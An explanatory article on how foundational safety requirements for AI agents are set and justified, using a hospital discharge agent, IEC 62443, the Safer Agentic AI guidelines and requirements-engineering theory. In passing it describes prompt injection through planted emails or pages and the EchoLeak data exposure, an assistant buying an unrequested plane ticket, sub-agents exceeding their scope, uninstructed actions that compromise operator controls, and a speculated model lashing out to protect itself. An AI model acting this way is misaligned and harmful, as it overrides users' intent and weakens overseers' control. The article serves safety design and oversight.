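# Foundational safety requirements for AI agents and how they are set and justified

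## AI agents, harm and the language of requirements

Safety requirements for AI agents specify what must be true for people to be acceptably safe while an agent works, and who must ensure this. Foundational requirements apply whatever technique a developer uses to build the agent, and more detailed requirements follow from them. The subject draws on AI research for its account of what agents are and how they fail, and on safety engineering for most of its vocabulary. Safety engineering developed around aircraft, chemical plants and other dangerous machinery.

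### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through tools, with limited human supervision. A tool is any software the agent can call, such as a web browser, a database query or a payment service. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind that powers a chatbot. The software around the model, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness executes the model's tool calls and runs a control loop that continues from turn to turn without a person stepping in. On each turn the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome, which feeds into the next turn.

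Suppose a patient needs a follow-up appointment. A chatbot can explain how to book one, but an agent can book it without being given the steps in advance. It opens the booking system, finds the clinic full on Tuesday and books Thursday instead.

Researchers disagree about which systems count as agents. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from the GPT-4 period, treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree. They considered a system more agentic if it pursues harder goals, works in a more complex environment, adapts better to the unexpected and needs less human intervention. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, count only systems that take many steps and act across several external systems. Their definition excludes a single model call inside a larger pipeline, which some practitioners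 also call an agent. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, include explicit human oversight in their definition. That seems a mistake for present purposes, because agents running without oversight need requirements most. Oversight is better treated as something that a requirement has to secure.

The executive order of 29 September 2026, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, directs US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". It defines the new term by reference to the old one in the US Code, so an "SI agent" is an AI agent and need not be unusually able. The term appears throughout *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal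 cybersecurity agency (CISA). The guidance's definition of an agent also allows for one made up of several sub-agents, with further software to coordinate them.

### Why acting changes the safety problem

A chatbot produces text that someone still has to read and act on. An agent with access to files and business applications can do damage directly, and *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists leaked private data, overwritten files and unauthorised decisions as examples. Filtering helps less against this kind of damage. An operator can block a harmful sentence before it reaches a reader, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that no filter can recall an email the agent has sent or a payment it has made. The same paper calls agent actions irreversible, but some can be undone. A clerk can cancel a wrong appointment, and a bad draft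 hurts nobody until someone uses it. Designers can therefore reserve the irreversible actions for people.

Agents also chain their steps, so later steps build on early mistakes. Qi and colleagues warn that a minor error near the start of a run can cascade into actions with serious effects. As a rough illustration, if each step goes right with probability $p$, independently of the rest, then all $n$ steps go right with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.99$ and $n = 20$, that is about 0.82, so nearly one run in five contains a mistake. Real agents do not quite fit this model. They sometimes notice and repair their own errors, and a misreading at step 3 can spoil everything after it, so errors tend to cluster. Either way, the accuracy of single answers is a poor guide to the safety of a whole run. Testers also cannot try every path in advance, since agents meet situations that their designers did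 not foresee, a feature that *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls open-endedness.

An agent needs permissions to act, such as accounts, passwords and access to records. These permissions, the agent's tools and the systems it can communicate with make up its action space, the set of things it can do. Anyone who can influence the agent can use some of those abilities too. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. Qi and colleagues observe that such an attack may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but can make an agent with tools run unauthorised code or steal data. Their example is EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

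Permissions cause a second problem after an agent has acted. Agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and then nobody can tell which agent acted, or on whose authority. Evidence suggests that developers can't solve all these problems by making the underlying model well behaved in conversation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which agents complied with harmful requests more often than the same models did as chatbots.

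Agents act on their own between human checkpoints, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conclude that this autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have prevented this by training a more reliable model, and the deployer, the company that built the assistant on that model, could have made purchases wait for approval. The user could have kept the authority to make purchases, and the airline could have asked for a human's confirmation. Because each party can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm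 that would otherwise go uncompensated.

Stopping an agent that has already gone wrong may also be difficult. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that cutting off one machine may not be enough when the agent can still reach other tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes mounting incidents with AI agents and a general lack of standardised safety practices among their developers. Governments have begun to write down what they expect. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out NIST's ten tenets for giving agents identities and access rights. In an opinion piece titled *NIST published the script for rogue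 AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that NIST's safety playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed.

### An agent that prepares patients for discharge

Arora and colleagues describe an agent that prepares patients on an acute hospital ward to go home, and whose mistakes could injure someone. They use it as a worked example of their method for specifying agents, on which they consulted two senior practitioners. They leave trials on real systems for later work.

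Discharge is a plausible job for an agent because the information sits in several places and much of it is free text, such as clinical notes and letters from insurers. The order of the steps also varies from patient to patient. An orchestrator, the coordinating part of the system, divides the work among three sub-agents:

- The medication agent reads the hospital's electronic health record and the pharmacy's records and reconciles them, which means comparing the lists of drugs and finding where they disagree.
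- The payer and scheduling agent deals with insurers' authorisation portals and with outpatient booking systems.
- The discharge agent drafts the instructions that the patient will take home.

The orchestrator looks for conflicts between the sub-agents' outputs and passes unresolved ones to clinical staff. Arora and colleagues sort its powers into three tiers. It may read the patient's chart, compare medication lists and retrieve scheduling information without asking anyone. It may also flag discrepancies and draft instructions, but these must wait for a clinician's review. Even if instructed to, it may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to a patient or change a standing medication order. It must stop when chart data has been missing for two hours, when a system it depends on is unavailable, or when a clinician overrides it. It must also pass a case to a clinician if it fails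 to resolve a conflict after "N" attempts, a number the example doesn't specify. None of the three tiers covers making a booking or filing an insurance request. A hospital using the design would have to choose a value for N and decide which tier these two actions belong in.

Arora and colleagues would also have the hospital show that the agent is useful. It would commit beforehand to a threshold of at least a 20 per cent reduction in discharge delays and medication reconciliation errors over 90 patient episodes, measured against clinical audit figures.

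Patients are the most exposed to harm. Arora and colleagues see the danger in a sub-agent acting beyond its sanctioned scope, for instance by altering a medication order. But a sub-agent can also contribute to an injury while staying within its scope. It might compare two lists, one of them out of date, and produce a tidy draft with the wrong dose, which a busy clinician then signs. Less dramatic failures matter too. If nobody books a follow-up appointment, a complication can go unnoticed. A stalled insurance request can keep one patient in a bed that another needs, and a leaked record can expose a diagnosis that the patient had kept private. Clinicians are also at risk because they are accountable for what they sign.

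### From harm to evidence

A single case can illustrate the basic vocabulary. Suppose a surgeon has replaced a patient's blood thinner with another, but the pharmacy's record still lists the old drug. The medication agent merges the two lists without detecting the conflict, and the draft instructions list both drugs for the patient to take.

A *harm* is a loss that someone suffers. In this case the patient goes home, takes both drugs and has a serious bleed.

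A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to such a loss under some conditions. The faulty draft is a hazard while it waits for a signature. It leads to harm only if the clinician overlooks the mistake and the patient follows the instructions. Safety engineers distinguish hazards from losses because staff can find and remove a hazard before anyone is hurt.

The US guidance on incidents also covers events that precede injury, though on a different basis. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A "near-miss" is a case in which such an incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but did not occur. The agencies count an action that an attacker induces through prompt injection as instructed, so they do not treat it as the primary cause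 of a control incident. This distinction helps investigators work out why an agent misbehaved. But an analysis that starts from harm has to cover both agent errors and attacks, because a patient given a double dose of blood thinner suffers the same harm whether the agent blundered or an attacker planted a false note in the chart.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose that in 1,000 discharges the agent produces 20 faulty drafts, and clinicians miss one in ten of them. Two patients then go home with faulty instructions. A hospital might tolerate that for the sake of quicker discharges if the worst outcome were a mild rash, but it could hardly do so if a patient might have a fatal bleed.

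A *safety goal* is a high-level statement of the harm to avoid or the condition to preserve. One goal for the discharge agent is that no patient is harmed by a medication error on leaving hospital. Nobody can test this goal directly, because it doesn't specify what to inspect or whom to ask.

A *requirement* turns the goal into something a particular party must bring about. For example, the hospital must ensure that a clinician resolves every conflict between a patient's medication lists before the patient receives discharge instructions. The hospital is the *duty holder*, the organisation answerable for meeting the requirement, and an inspector with access to the records could check whether it had done so.

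A *control* is a measure to reduce a risk or help meet a requirement. For instance, the hospital's IT department could block the agent's account from sending messages to patients. This applies the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task needs. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend this principle, and they also recommend telling the agent plainly what lies outside its task. Such an instruction is also a control, but it is weaker than the account restriction because the model may fail to follow it or an attacker may get the model to ignore it, while the restriction would still block the messages in either case.

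*Evidence* is information that bears on whether the duty holder has met the requirement and whether the controls work. Hospital staff might plant conflicting medication lists in 200 practice charts and count how many of the conflicts reach a clinician. A perfect score would be good evidence that the agent can detect conflicts, but much weaker evidence about what busy, tired clinicians do next, which the requirement also covers. The hospital would also need to check signed instructions against the patients' charts to see whether clinicians had resolved the conflicts or merely signed the drafts.

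## What makes a safety requirement foundational

The hospital has clinicians resolve conflicts between medication lists, and it might also require the medication agent to retry a failed pharmacy query three times. Both requirements affect safety, but the retry rule only makes sense for software that queries a pharmacy database, and the hospital would adopt it to meet the broader duty. The word "foundational" distinguishes the broader duty from rules like this one. Guidelines for AI agents from 2024 and an older security standard for industrial plants both use the word, but in different senses.

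### Safety Foundational Requirements

A working group of 25 experts, led by the technology ethicist Nell Watson and the systems engineer Ali Hessami, built its guidelines for AI agents around what it calls Safety Foundational Requirements (SFRs). The group published an early outline, *Safer Agentic AI Foundations* (Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group, 2024), in May and a draft first volume, *Guidelines For Agentic AI Safety Volume 1* (Watson, Hessami and colleagues, 2024), in September.

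The May outline has eight "drivers", factors that promote safety, such as goal alignment and security. It also has seven "inhibitors", such as deception and competitive pressure. SFRs turn these factors into duties. The group describes them as "macro goals" that establish safety obligations for particular parties, so an SFR sits somewhere between a safety goal and a requirement. The outline works through goal alignment as a demonstration, in a table whose main parts are:

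- The goal, a paragraph on what the driver should achieve. Under goal alignment, an agent's goals should broadly fit humane values and the user's intention, and people should keep control over any intermediate goals it forms.
- The SFR, which is the obligation itself. The first one begins: "Goals and subgoals, defined by stakeholders or the system, must align with human values".
- The class. A normative SFR is mandatory for anyone seeking certification. An instructive SFR is only recommended, and an organisation that ignores it can still qualify.
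- The duty holders, who must meet the obligation.
- The required evidence, which an assessor would ask to see. For goal alignment this includes a mechanism for screening the goals that users enter, records of how the agent broke goals into subgoals, and an agreed level of risk above which a person must take part in setting a subgoal.

The outline lists five kinds of duty holder. A developer designs and builds a component or system, and an integrator combines components into a whole, tests it and installs it. An operator delivers the service. A maintainer monitors, repairs and upgrades the system, and a regulator enforces standards and laws. The September draft adds the user. One organisation can hold several roles. In the discharge example, the company that built the language model is a developer, the firm that connects the three sub-agents to the hospital's records is the integrator, and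 the hospital is the operator.

None of the duty holders is an AI system. The Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group also wants every system to have a nominal owner who is legally responsible for what it does, and humans to keep authority over any AI that monitors other AI. That seems right, since an agent has no money to compensate an injured patient and can't be punished by losing a licence.

Goal alignment has four SFRs. All four are normative rather than instructive, and each applies to all five kinds of duty holder. Giving every duty to everyone weakens the idea of a duty holder, because if the hospital, the integrator and the regulator all have the same duty, each can blame the others when a patient is hurt.

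The group expected to release full guidelines by November 2024. Watson and Hessami have since written *Safer Agentic AI*, a book for senior professionals that expands on the framework. On the project's website, they list nine drivers and seven inhibitors, with responsible governance as the additional driver. *A Blueprint for Safe Agentic AI Adoption*, an article from the book's publisher, Kogan Page, draws on the group's work and gives organisations ten practices, but it does not call any of them an SFR or sort them into normative and instructive.

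### The seven foundational requirements of IEC 62443

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, had used the word "foundational" years earlier in its IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in factories and process plants. Part 3-3 of the series, *Industrial communication networks* (2013), divides seven foundational requirements into 51 system requirements.

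| Foundational requirement | System requirements | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | 13 | Account management |
| Use control | 12 | Authorization enforcement |
| System integrity | 9 | Input validation |
| Data confidentiality | 3 | Use of cryptography |
| Restricted data flow | 4 | Network segmentation |
| Timely response to events | 2 | Continuous monitoring |
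| Resource availability | 8 | Control system backup |

Each system requirement comes with a rationale, possible enhancements and a statement of what each of the four security levels requires. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* characterises the levels by the skills, motivation, means and resources of the attacker a system should withstand.

A plant's owner sets levels through a risk assessment, which IEC requires in another part of the series. The assessment divides the plant into zones, which are groups of assets, and conduits, the channels between them, and each gets a target level according to its risks. The controls of a chemical reactor would probably get a higher target than a computer that prints visitor badges. Designers use the target to work out which system requirements and enhancements they need. The seven foundational requirements stay the same at every level, and IEC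 (2019) reuses them to organise its requirements for individual components.

"Foundational" therefore describes a requirement's position in a hierarchy. The seven are headings under which IEC can derive more detailed requirements for systems, components and levels. On their own they are hardly requirements, since a heading such as "Restricted data flow" doesn't give any particular party something to meet. PLCnext's *Foundational Requirements (FR) and System Requirements (SR)* explains that the seven address all stakeholders of a plant. Responsibility becomes definite lower in the hierarchy, when an owner sets a target level and a supplier or integrator has to build something that reaches it. In this respect, an IEC foundational requirement is closer to a driver in the Safer Agentic AI scheme than to an SFR.

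The IEC scheme is stronger on independence from technique. It specifies the functions a system must provide and lets designers decide how to provide them, partly to protect competition and innovation. Some lower-level system requirements do cover particular techniques. One covers passwords, and another covers public key certificates, which prove a device's identity cryptographically. If a plant replaced its passwords with fingerprint readers, the password requirement would no longer apply, but the plant would still need to identify its users. Control Global's *IEC 62443 and zero trust* (2025) makes a similar case for keeping the foundational core as plants move to "zero trust", an approach that doesn't automatically trust users or devices because they are inside the network.

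The two uses may be related. Hessami chairs a subgroup of an IEC cybersecurity committee, according to Kogan Page's author profile *Ali Hessami*. He could have carried the phrase from one use to the other, but that is a guess.

### Five marks

Combining the two uses gives a more useful notion than either on its own. The SFRs contribute duty holders and evidence, while IEC contributes derivation and a firmer independence from technique. A foundational safety requirement should then have five marks:

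- It traces to a harm. Someone can name the loss and explain how failing to meet the requirement could lead to it.
- It does not depend on a technique. It would still make sense if the developer rebuilt the agent in a different way.
- It has a duty holder with the power to meet it.
- Evidence can support or refute the claim that the duty holder has met it.
- Other requirements are derivable from it, and it comes directly from a safety goal.

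The hospital's duty over medication conflicts has all five properties. Failure can lead to a serious bleed. The duty would stay the same if the hospital replaced the language model with a rule-based program, or with a clerk comparing two printouts. The hospital controls its own discharge procedure, and an inspector could detect a failure by comparing signed instructions with patients' charts. Several narrower requirements follow from the duty. The medication agent has to detect conflicts, its account must not be able to send instructions to patients, and clinicians need enough time to read what they sign. One advantage of starting with the hospital's duty is that it leads to requirements that don't concern software, such as the last one.

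Independence from technique is a matter of degree, because any requirement about subgoals assumes a system that forms subgoals. A requirement is independent enough if it would still apply after the changes a developer might plausibly make in the next few years. Being the source of other requirements is relative too. The retry rule leads to further requirements, such as a limit on how long each query may take, and almost any requirement above the lowest level could be called a source of others. So a foundational requirement must also come directly from a safety goal, with no other requirement in between. Two competent teams could still disagree about which requirements are foundational, depending on how they worded the goal.

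Whether a party can meet a requirement matters as much as whether it is named as responsible. One of the SFRs for goal alignment requires oversight and control of threats that emerge from the combined goals of large numbers of agents. A hospital can oversee its own three sub-agents, but not the agents that insurers and other hospitals run. The matching evidence covers only contributing to, and complying with, whatever overarching monitoring exists. A hospital could do that, and the SFR would be better if its wording matched the evidence.

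The marks also sort the publisher's ten practices fairly well. Least privilege nearly passes but needs a named duty holder. The advice to build in memory, planning logic and self-verification routines fails because it prescribes a design, and some future agent might be safer without a memory. Working with standards bodies is sensible, but its connection to any particular injury is too loose for an inspector to trace.

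### Importance, minimums and exceptions

A foundational requirement need not be the most important one. Importance depends on how much harm a measure prevents, or how urgently someone must act on it. Blocking the discharge agent's account from sending messages might prevent more injuries than anything else the hospital does, but the block is still a derived measure, which the hospital could drop if the agent had no connection to patients. The Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group handles importance separately by giving its drivers numerical weights, with goal alignment weighted highest. IEC's numbering does not appear to be a ranking, since availability comes seventh even though IEC names it among the main security concerns of industrial plants.

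"Foundational" and "minimum" also mean different things. The May outline sorts SFRs into three levels of certification. Baseline SFRs are the minimum and apply to every product. Products with a medium impact must also meet the Compliant SFRs, and those with the highest impact on society must meet the Critical ones as well. Critical requirements are still SFRs, though most products will never have to meet them. Conversely, a rule about password length could be a minimum requirement without being foundational. A minimum is also relative to a goal. IEC, for example, describes its system requirements as a minimum set for reaching progressively stricter security levels.

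Foundational requirements can also have exceptions. IEC permits exceptions to some system requirements, for instance where meeting one would violate a control system's fundamental operational needs. The designer may then have to provide and document a compensating countermeasure, which is another way of getting the protection. A hospital needs similar exceptions. If a fire forces staff to empty a ward in ten minutes, no clinician will stop to reconcile medication lists. The hospital could plan for this by having a pharmacist telephone every evacuated patient the same day. Unlike an exception that a tired clinician invents on a busy afternoon, one that the hospital has written down beforehand with a substitute leaves the requirement intact.

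### Hard cases from the guidelines

The duty to align an agent's goals with human values is hard to treat as foundational because no audit could show a failure to comply, even though the duty traces to harm and assumes no particular technique. Suppose a patient's family wants him to stay in hospital one more night, while a ward manager needs the bed for someone waiting in the emergency department. Both can appeal to human values, so the hospital can claim that it complied whichever way the agent schedules the discharge. The Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group recognises this difficulty and lists conflicts between stakeholders' values, changes in values over time and the lack of common criteria for encoding them among the inhibitors of value alignment.

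The required evidence only partly closes the gap. Much of it shows only that a mechanism exists, and a hospital's screening mechanism can still let bad goals through. The threshold for human involvement is better, because it suggests a duty that an inspector could check. For example, the hospital must ensure that a clinician approves any subgoal that could change a patient's treatment or discharge date. This duty has all five marks, and alignment with human values can again be the safety goal behind it. A broad duty like the original can cover harms that nobody thought to list. That breadth is a good reason to consider the goal when deriving requirements, but it does not make the goal auditable.

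Another SFR under goal alignment requires that auditors be able to see the reward policy, the rules by which training scores an agent's behaviour. This wording fits only agents that learned from rewards, and the text mentions a specific training method, hierarchical reinforcement learning. A developer who wrote a rule-based scheduler has no reward policy to show. The requirement would cover both kinds of agent if it instead required developers to show auditors whatever they used to shape the agent's behaviour, such as a reward policy or a rulebook.

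Where risks emerge across a supply chain, the Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group suggests that the parties may need collective liability. A requirement could impose joint and several liability, under which an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, who then settle the shares among themselves. A patient who bled after taking two blood thinners could claim everything from the hospital, and the hospital could pursue the integrator. The rule helps because a patient has little hope of working out which of several companies made the mistake. It also works for any kind of agent, it is easy to verify, and requirements for insurance, contracts and records would follow from it. Its connection to harm is less direct because compensation comes after the injury, although the prospect of paying may make companies more careful.

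The difficulty with joint and several liability is who the requirement should apply to. Companies can promise in a contract to cover one another's losses, but only a legislature or the courts can create a general rule of liability. The May outline gives regulators the job of enforcing laws, not making them. Joint and several liability could be foundational as a demand on lawmakers, but a developer can only be asked for something narrower, such as accepting it in every contract with a hospital.

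The normative duty to develop a consciousness model has the weakest case for being foundational. Such a model is presumably an account of what consciousness in an AI system would be and how to recognise it. In the May outline, the group lists the emergence of feelings and suffering among its frontier uncertainties, and warns that even an aligned model might lash out to stop itself from being tortured. An agent that could suffer might also be a victim itself. But each step towards these harms is speculative, and the duty does little to prevent any of them. An assessor could confirm that a developer had written the account, but could not tell whether it was right without an accepted test for consciousness. It is also unclear what the hospital or its integrator should do differently once the account is written. The duty belongs on a research agenda. If research produced a credible test, a requirement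 to apply it before deployment could become foundational.

### When nearly everything is normative

Nearly every SFR in the September draft is normative, as were all four in the May outline's demonstration. The class is therefore a poor guide to priorities and would barely help a hospital with a limited budget decide where to begin.

The best reply is that the class is meant to show the consequences of failing to meet an SFR, not to rank SFRs. Missing a normative SFR, unlike an instructive one, puts certification at risk, and only normative SFRs oblige the organisation to produce evidence. Similarly, almost every clause in a fire code is mandatory, but the word "mandatory" still has meaning. Priorities can come from elsewhere, such as the weights on the drivers or the levels of certification.

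This reply is sound, but it depends on an assessment with consequences. In the two-stage assessment outlined in May, an assessor would first look for critical findings among the normative requirements, then give an overall score from 1 to 5, with 3 as the typical pass mark. This weakens "mandatory", because an application could pass despite a failure that the assessor judged less than critical, and strong results could make up for weak ones in the overall score. The September draft has neither the pass mark nor the three levels, so the consequences that would give the class its meaning are less definite.

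The reply also assumes that organisations can meet every normative SFR, which is doubtful for the consciousness model. If assessors enforced that SFR strictly, they would certify nobody. If they accepted any plausible document, developers would learn that paperwork can satisfy a normative SFR, and might treat the duty to control an agent's subgoals the same way. Moving the consciousness model to the instructive class would take little away from the guidelines and would make the other normative SFRs easier to take seriously.

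## How a requirement differs from a technical specification

The integrator that connects the discharge agent to the hospital's records can program a tool to block unsigned messages, but it can't program a clinician to check a draft. So a foundational requirement needs a technical specification that describes what the built system does at its interface and that engineers can implement and check. A team that confuses the requirement with the specification may deliver software that passes every test while patients still come to harm.

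### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the difference in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They distinguish the machine, the computer system a project will build, from the environment, the part of the real world that matters to the project. Looking back on the paper, Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

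Their account uses three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course notes, defines in the paper's terms:

- A requirement, $R$, describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. On the ward, no patient receives instructions that a clinician has not checked.
- A specification, $S$, also expresses a wish, but one that engineers can implement directly. On the ward, the sending tool refuses any message without a clinician's signature. Clinicians use this tool to release instructions, since the agent may not send anything to patients itself.
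- A domain assumption, $K$, is a claim about how the environment is, whatever the machine does. On the ward, clinicians read what they sign.

The three fit together as follows:

$$K, S \vdash R$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "entails", so anyone who accepts $K$ and $S$ can deduce $R$ by logic alone. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes $E$ instead of $K$ and explains why the relation has to be an entailment. The statement "if $K$ and $S$ are true, then $R$ is true" might hold only because of a fact about the ward that nobody wrote down, whereas an entailment must follow from $K$ and $S$ alone.

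$K$ is necessary because the machine has contact with only a small part of the environment. In Jackson's example, a lift controller can switch the motor on and sense when the car reaches a floor, but it can't detect a passenger who gives up waiting and takes the stairs. In the same way, the sending tool can detect a signature but not whether anyone read the page. $S$ can therefore refer only to signatures, and $K$ is needed to connect them to the checking that $R$ requires.

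Writing the argument out in full shows that "clinicians read what they sign" is not quite enough. For any set of discharge instructions $m$:

- $S$: $\text{Sent}(m) \to \text{Signed}(m)$
- $K$: $\text{Signed}(m) \to \text{Checked}(m)$
- $R$: $\text{Received}(m) \to \text{Checked}(m)$

$S$ and $K$ together show that a clinician has checked everything the tool sends. To reach $R$, the hospital also has to assume $\text{Received}(m) \to \text{Sent}(m)$, which means that instructions reach patients only through the tool. That assumption fails if a nurse prints a draft and hands it over at the bedside. The argument also assumes that "signed" in $S$, which refers to a code in a database, matches "signed" in $K$, which refers to something a clinician does. The code can appear without the clinician if a colleague has borrowed her login.

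"Checked" is also a difficult word, because a clinician can read a page without checking it. Jackson recommends building descriptions from terms whose instances people can recognise reliably. He warns that even "flight" fails this test in an airline's system, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. The hospital could define "checked" to mean that a clinician has compared every drug and dose in the draft with the current medication orders. $K$ then becomes a stronger claim than "clinicians read what they sign", and one that is harder to defend for a busy ward.

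A language model complicates the division between machine and environment. Jackson requires that engineers be able to show, from logic and the properties of the computer alone, that a machine can satisfy $S$. They can show this for a tool that refuses unsigned messages, but not for "the medication agent finds every conflict", because nobody can deduce that from the model's code. The integrator would do better to treat the model as part of the environment and include its reliability in $K$. Jackson's account allows this, since the boundary depends on who is building what. For developers of an operating system's kernel, for example, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment. $S$ then covers only the tools and the harness, and claims about the model need evidence, just as claims about clinicians do.

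### When an assumption is false

Suppose clinicians sign one draft in twenty without reading it. Over 1,000 discharges, the sending tool blocks every unsigned message, so it meets $S$. But 50 patients receive instructions that no clinician has checked, so $R$ fails. If 2 per cent of drafts are faulty, about one of those 50 patients receives faulty instructions. Further tests of the tool would not reveal the problem, because the tool works as specified.

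According to van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, a similar mistake may have caused a serious incident when an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a rainy day. The braking logic seems to have relied on the assumption that a plane's wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. But on a wet runway a plane can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water while its wheels stay still.

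The hospital can respond by making $K$ true. Van Lamsweerde uses the term "expectation" for an assumption about what people will do, which no machine can enforce, and notes that bringing it about may take documented procedures. The hospital could limit how many drafts a clinician signs in a shift, set aside time for reading, and compare a sample of signed instructions with the charts each month. $K$ then has its own duty holder. This matters because the integrator, which is responsible for $S$, has no say over staffing.

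If clinicians still don't read the drafts, the integrator has to change $S$ so that $R$ rests on a safer assumption. For example, the tool could hide the doses in the draft until the clinician has entered them from the patient's chart, and refuse to send the instructions if the entered doses differ from the draft. This still depends on people, but a clinician can no longer approve a dose just by clicking. This check would slow down every discharge and wouldn't catch mistakes in the rest of the text.

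The hospital could also weaken $R$, for instance by requiring checks only for patients who take high-risk drugs. This is legitimate only if the original safety goal still holds, so the hospital would need good evidence that mistakes with the other drugs can't seriously hurt anyone. It could instead require checks on a percentage of instructions, such as 99 per cent. This is more realistic, since no claim about what people do is always true. But van Lamsweerde warns that probabilistic requirements make specifications much more complicated to derive, and that engineers have little support for handling them.

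The agent itself can also make an assumption false. Jackson insists that $K$ describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and he notes that human habits are notoriously hard to predict. Clinicians who write discharge instructions themselves know what the instructions contain. Once an agent writes them and is right 98 times in 100, clinicians will be tempted to skim. Observations from before the hospital installed the agent are therefore weak evidence for $K$, and a more accurate agent may make $K$ less likely to hold. The hospital should measure how carefully clinicians read the instructions after the agent has been running for some months, and again after any upgrade that makes it noticeably more accurate.

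### Safety properties that have nothing to do with harm

The word "safety" also causes confusion because it has a technical meaning in formal verification, where engineers try to prove that a model of a system behaves as intended. There, a *safety property* means that a stated event never happens, and its counterpart, a *liveness property*, means that a stated event eventually happens. The event in a safety property need not be harmful, so "the printer never prints page 2 before page 1" is a safety property.

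Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, use "safety" in both senses. They first describe it as preventing an agent's actions from causing unintended or harmful consequences, such as an incorrect trade that loses a user a lot of money. They then define 16 properties for a host agent, which has the same job as the orchestrator on the ward, and classify five of them as safety properties in the formal sense.

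They state the properties in temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. $AG$ means "at every moment of every possible run", and $AF$ means "at some point in every possible run". In slightly simplified notation, one safety property is:

$$AG(\text{invoke}(e) \to \text{validated}(e))$$

The host agent never calls a tool or agent that has not passed the system's validation process. A liveness property from the same list is $AG(\text{request} \to AF\ \text{response})$, which means every request eventually gets a response.

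Whether any of the five safety properties is also a safety requirement depends on what could happen if it failed. On the ward, they would sort roughly like this:

| Safety property | Possible failure on the ward | Safety requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| The host agent plans a task only after finding the tools and agents it will use in a registry | The plan relies on a booking service that no longer exists, and the run stalls | Usually not |
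| It starts only sub-tasks that are in its plan | A sub-agent changes a medication order that was not in the plan | Yes, but the plan itself may contain a harmful step |
| It calls only validated tools and agents | A fake pharmacy service supplies a false list of drugs | Yes |
| It starts a sub-task only when the sub-tasks it depends on are complete | The discharge agent drafts instructions before anyone has compared the medication lists | Yes, for this pair of sub-tasks |
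| It replies only after starting every sub-task | A clinician gets a reply before the medication check has begun | Too weak, since a check may have started without finishing |

Even the properties marked "yes" are specifications in Zave and Jackson's sense, because they concern events in software. They protect a patient only if certain domain assumptions hold, for example that a validated pharmacy service returns correct records. Whether they are also safety requirements depends on the setting. An agent that orders stationery could satisfy the same formulas, but hardly anyone would be at risk if it violated them.

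A system that does nothing would satisfy all five properties, because each only restricts what may happen when the host agent plans, calls something or replies. But doing nothing can also harm patients, for example when a conflict between medication lists never reaches anyone who can resolve it. Some safety requirements therefore need liveness properties. "Every conflict eventually reaches a clinician" is one, but it allows the conflict to reach the clinician after the patient has left. Jackson's form for liveness is more useful here because it includes a deadline: whenever a condition is true, cause an event within time $t$.

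### Articles and standards in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act separates requirements from technical detail in a similar way. Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk AI systems, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, it is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

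A presumption of conformity is weaker than an entailment, because an authority can rebut it with evidence that the system does not comply. The Act also uses "requirement" more broadly than Zave and Jackson do. Article 11, for example, requires technical documentation, not a particular outcome for patients. Article 14, on human oversight, is closer to Zave and Jackson's meaning.

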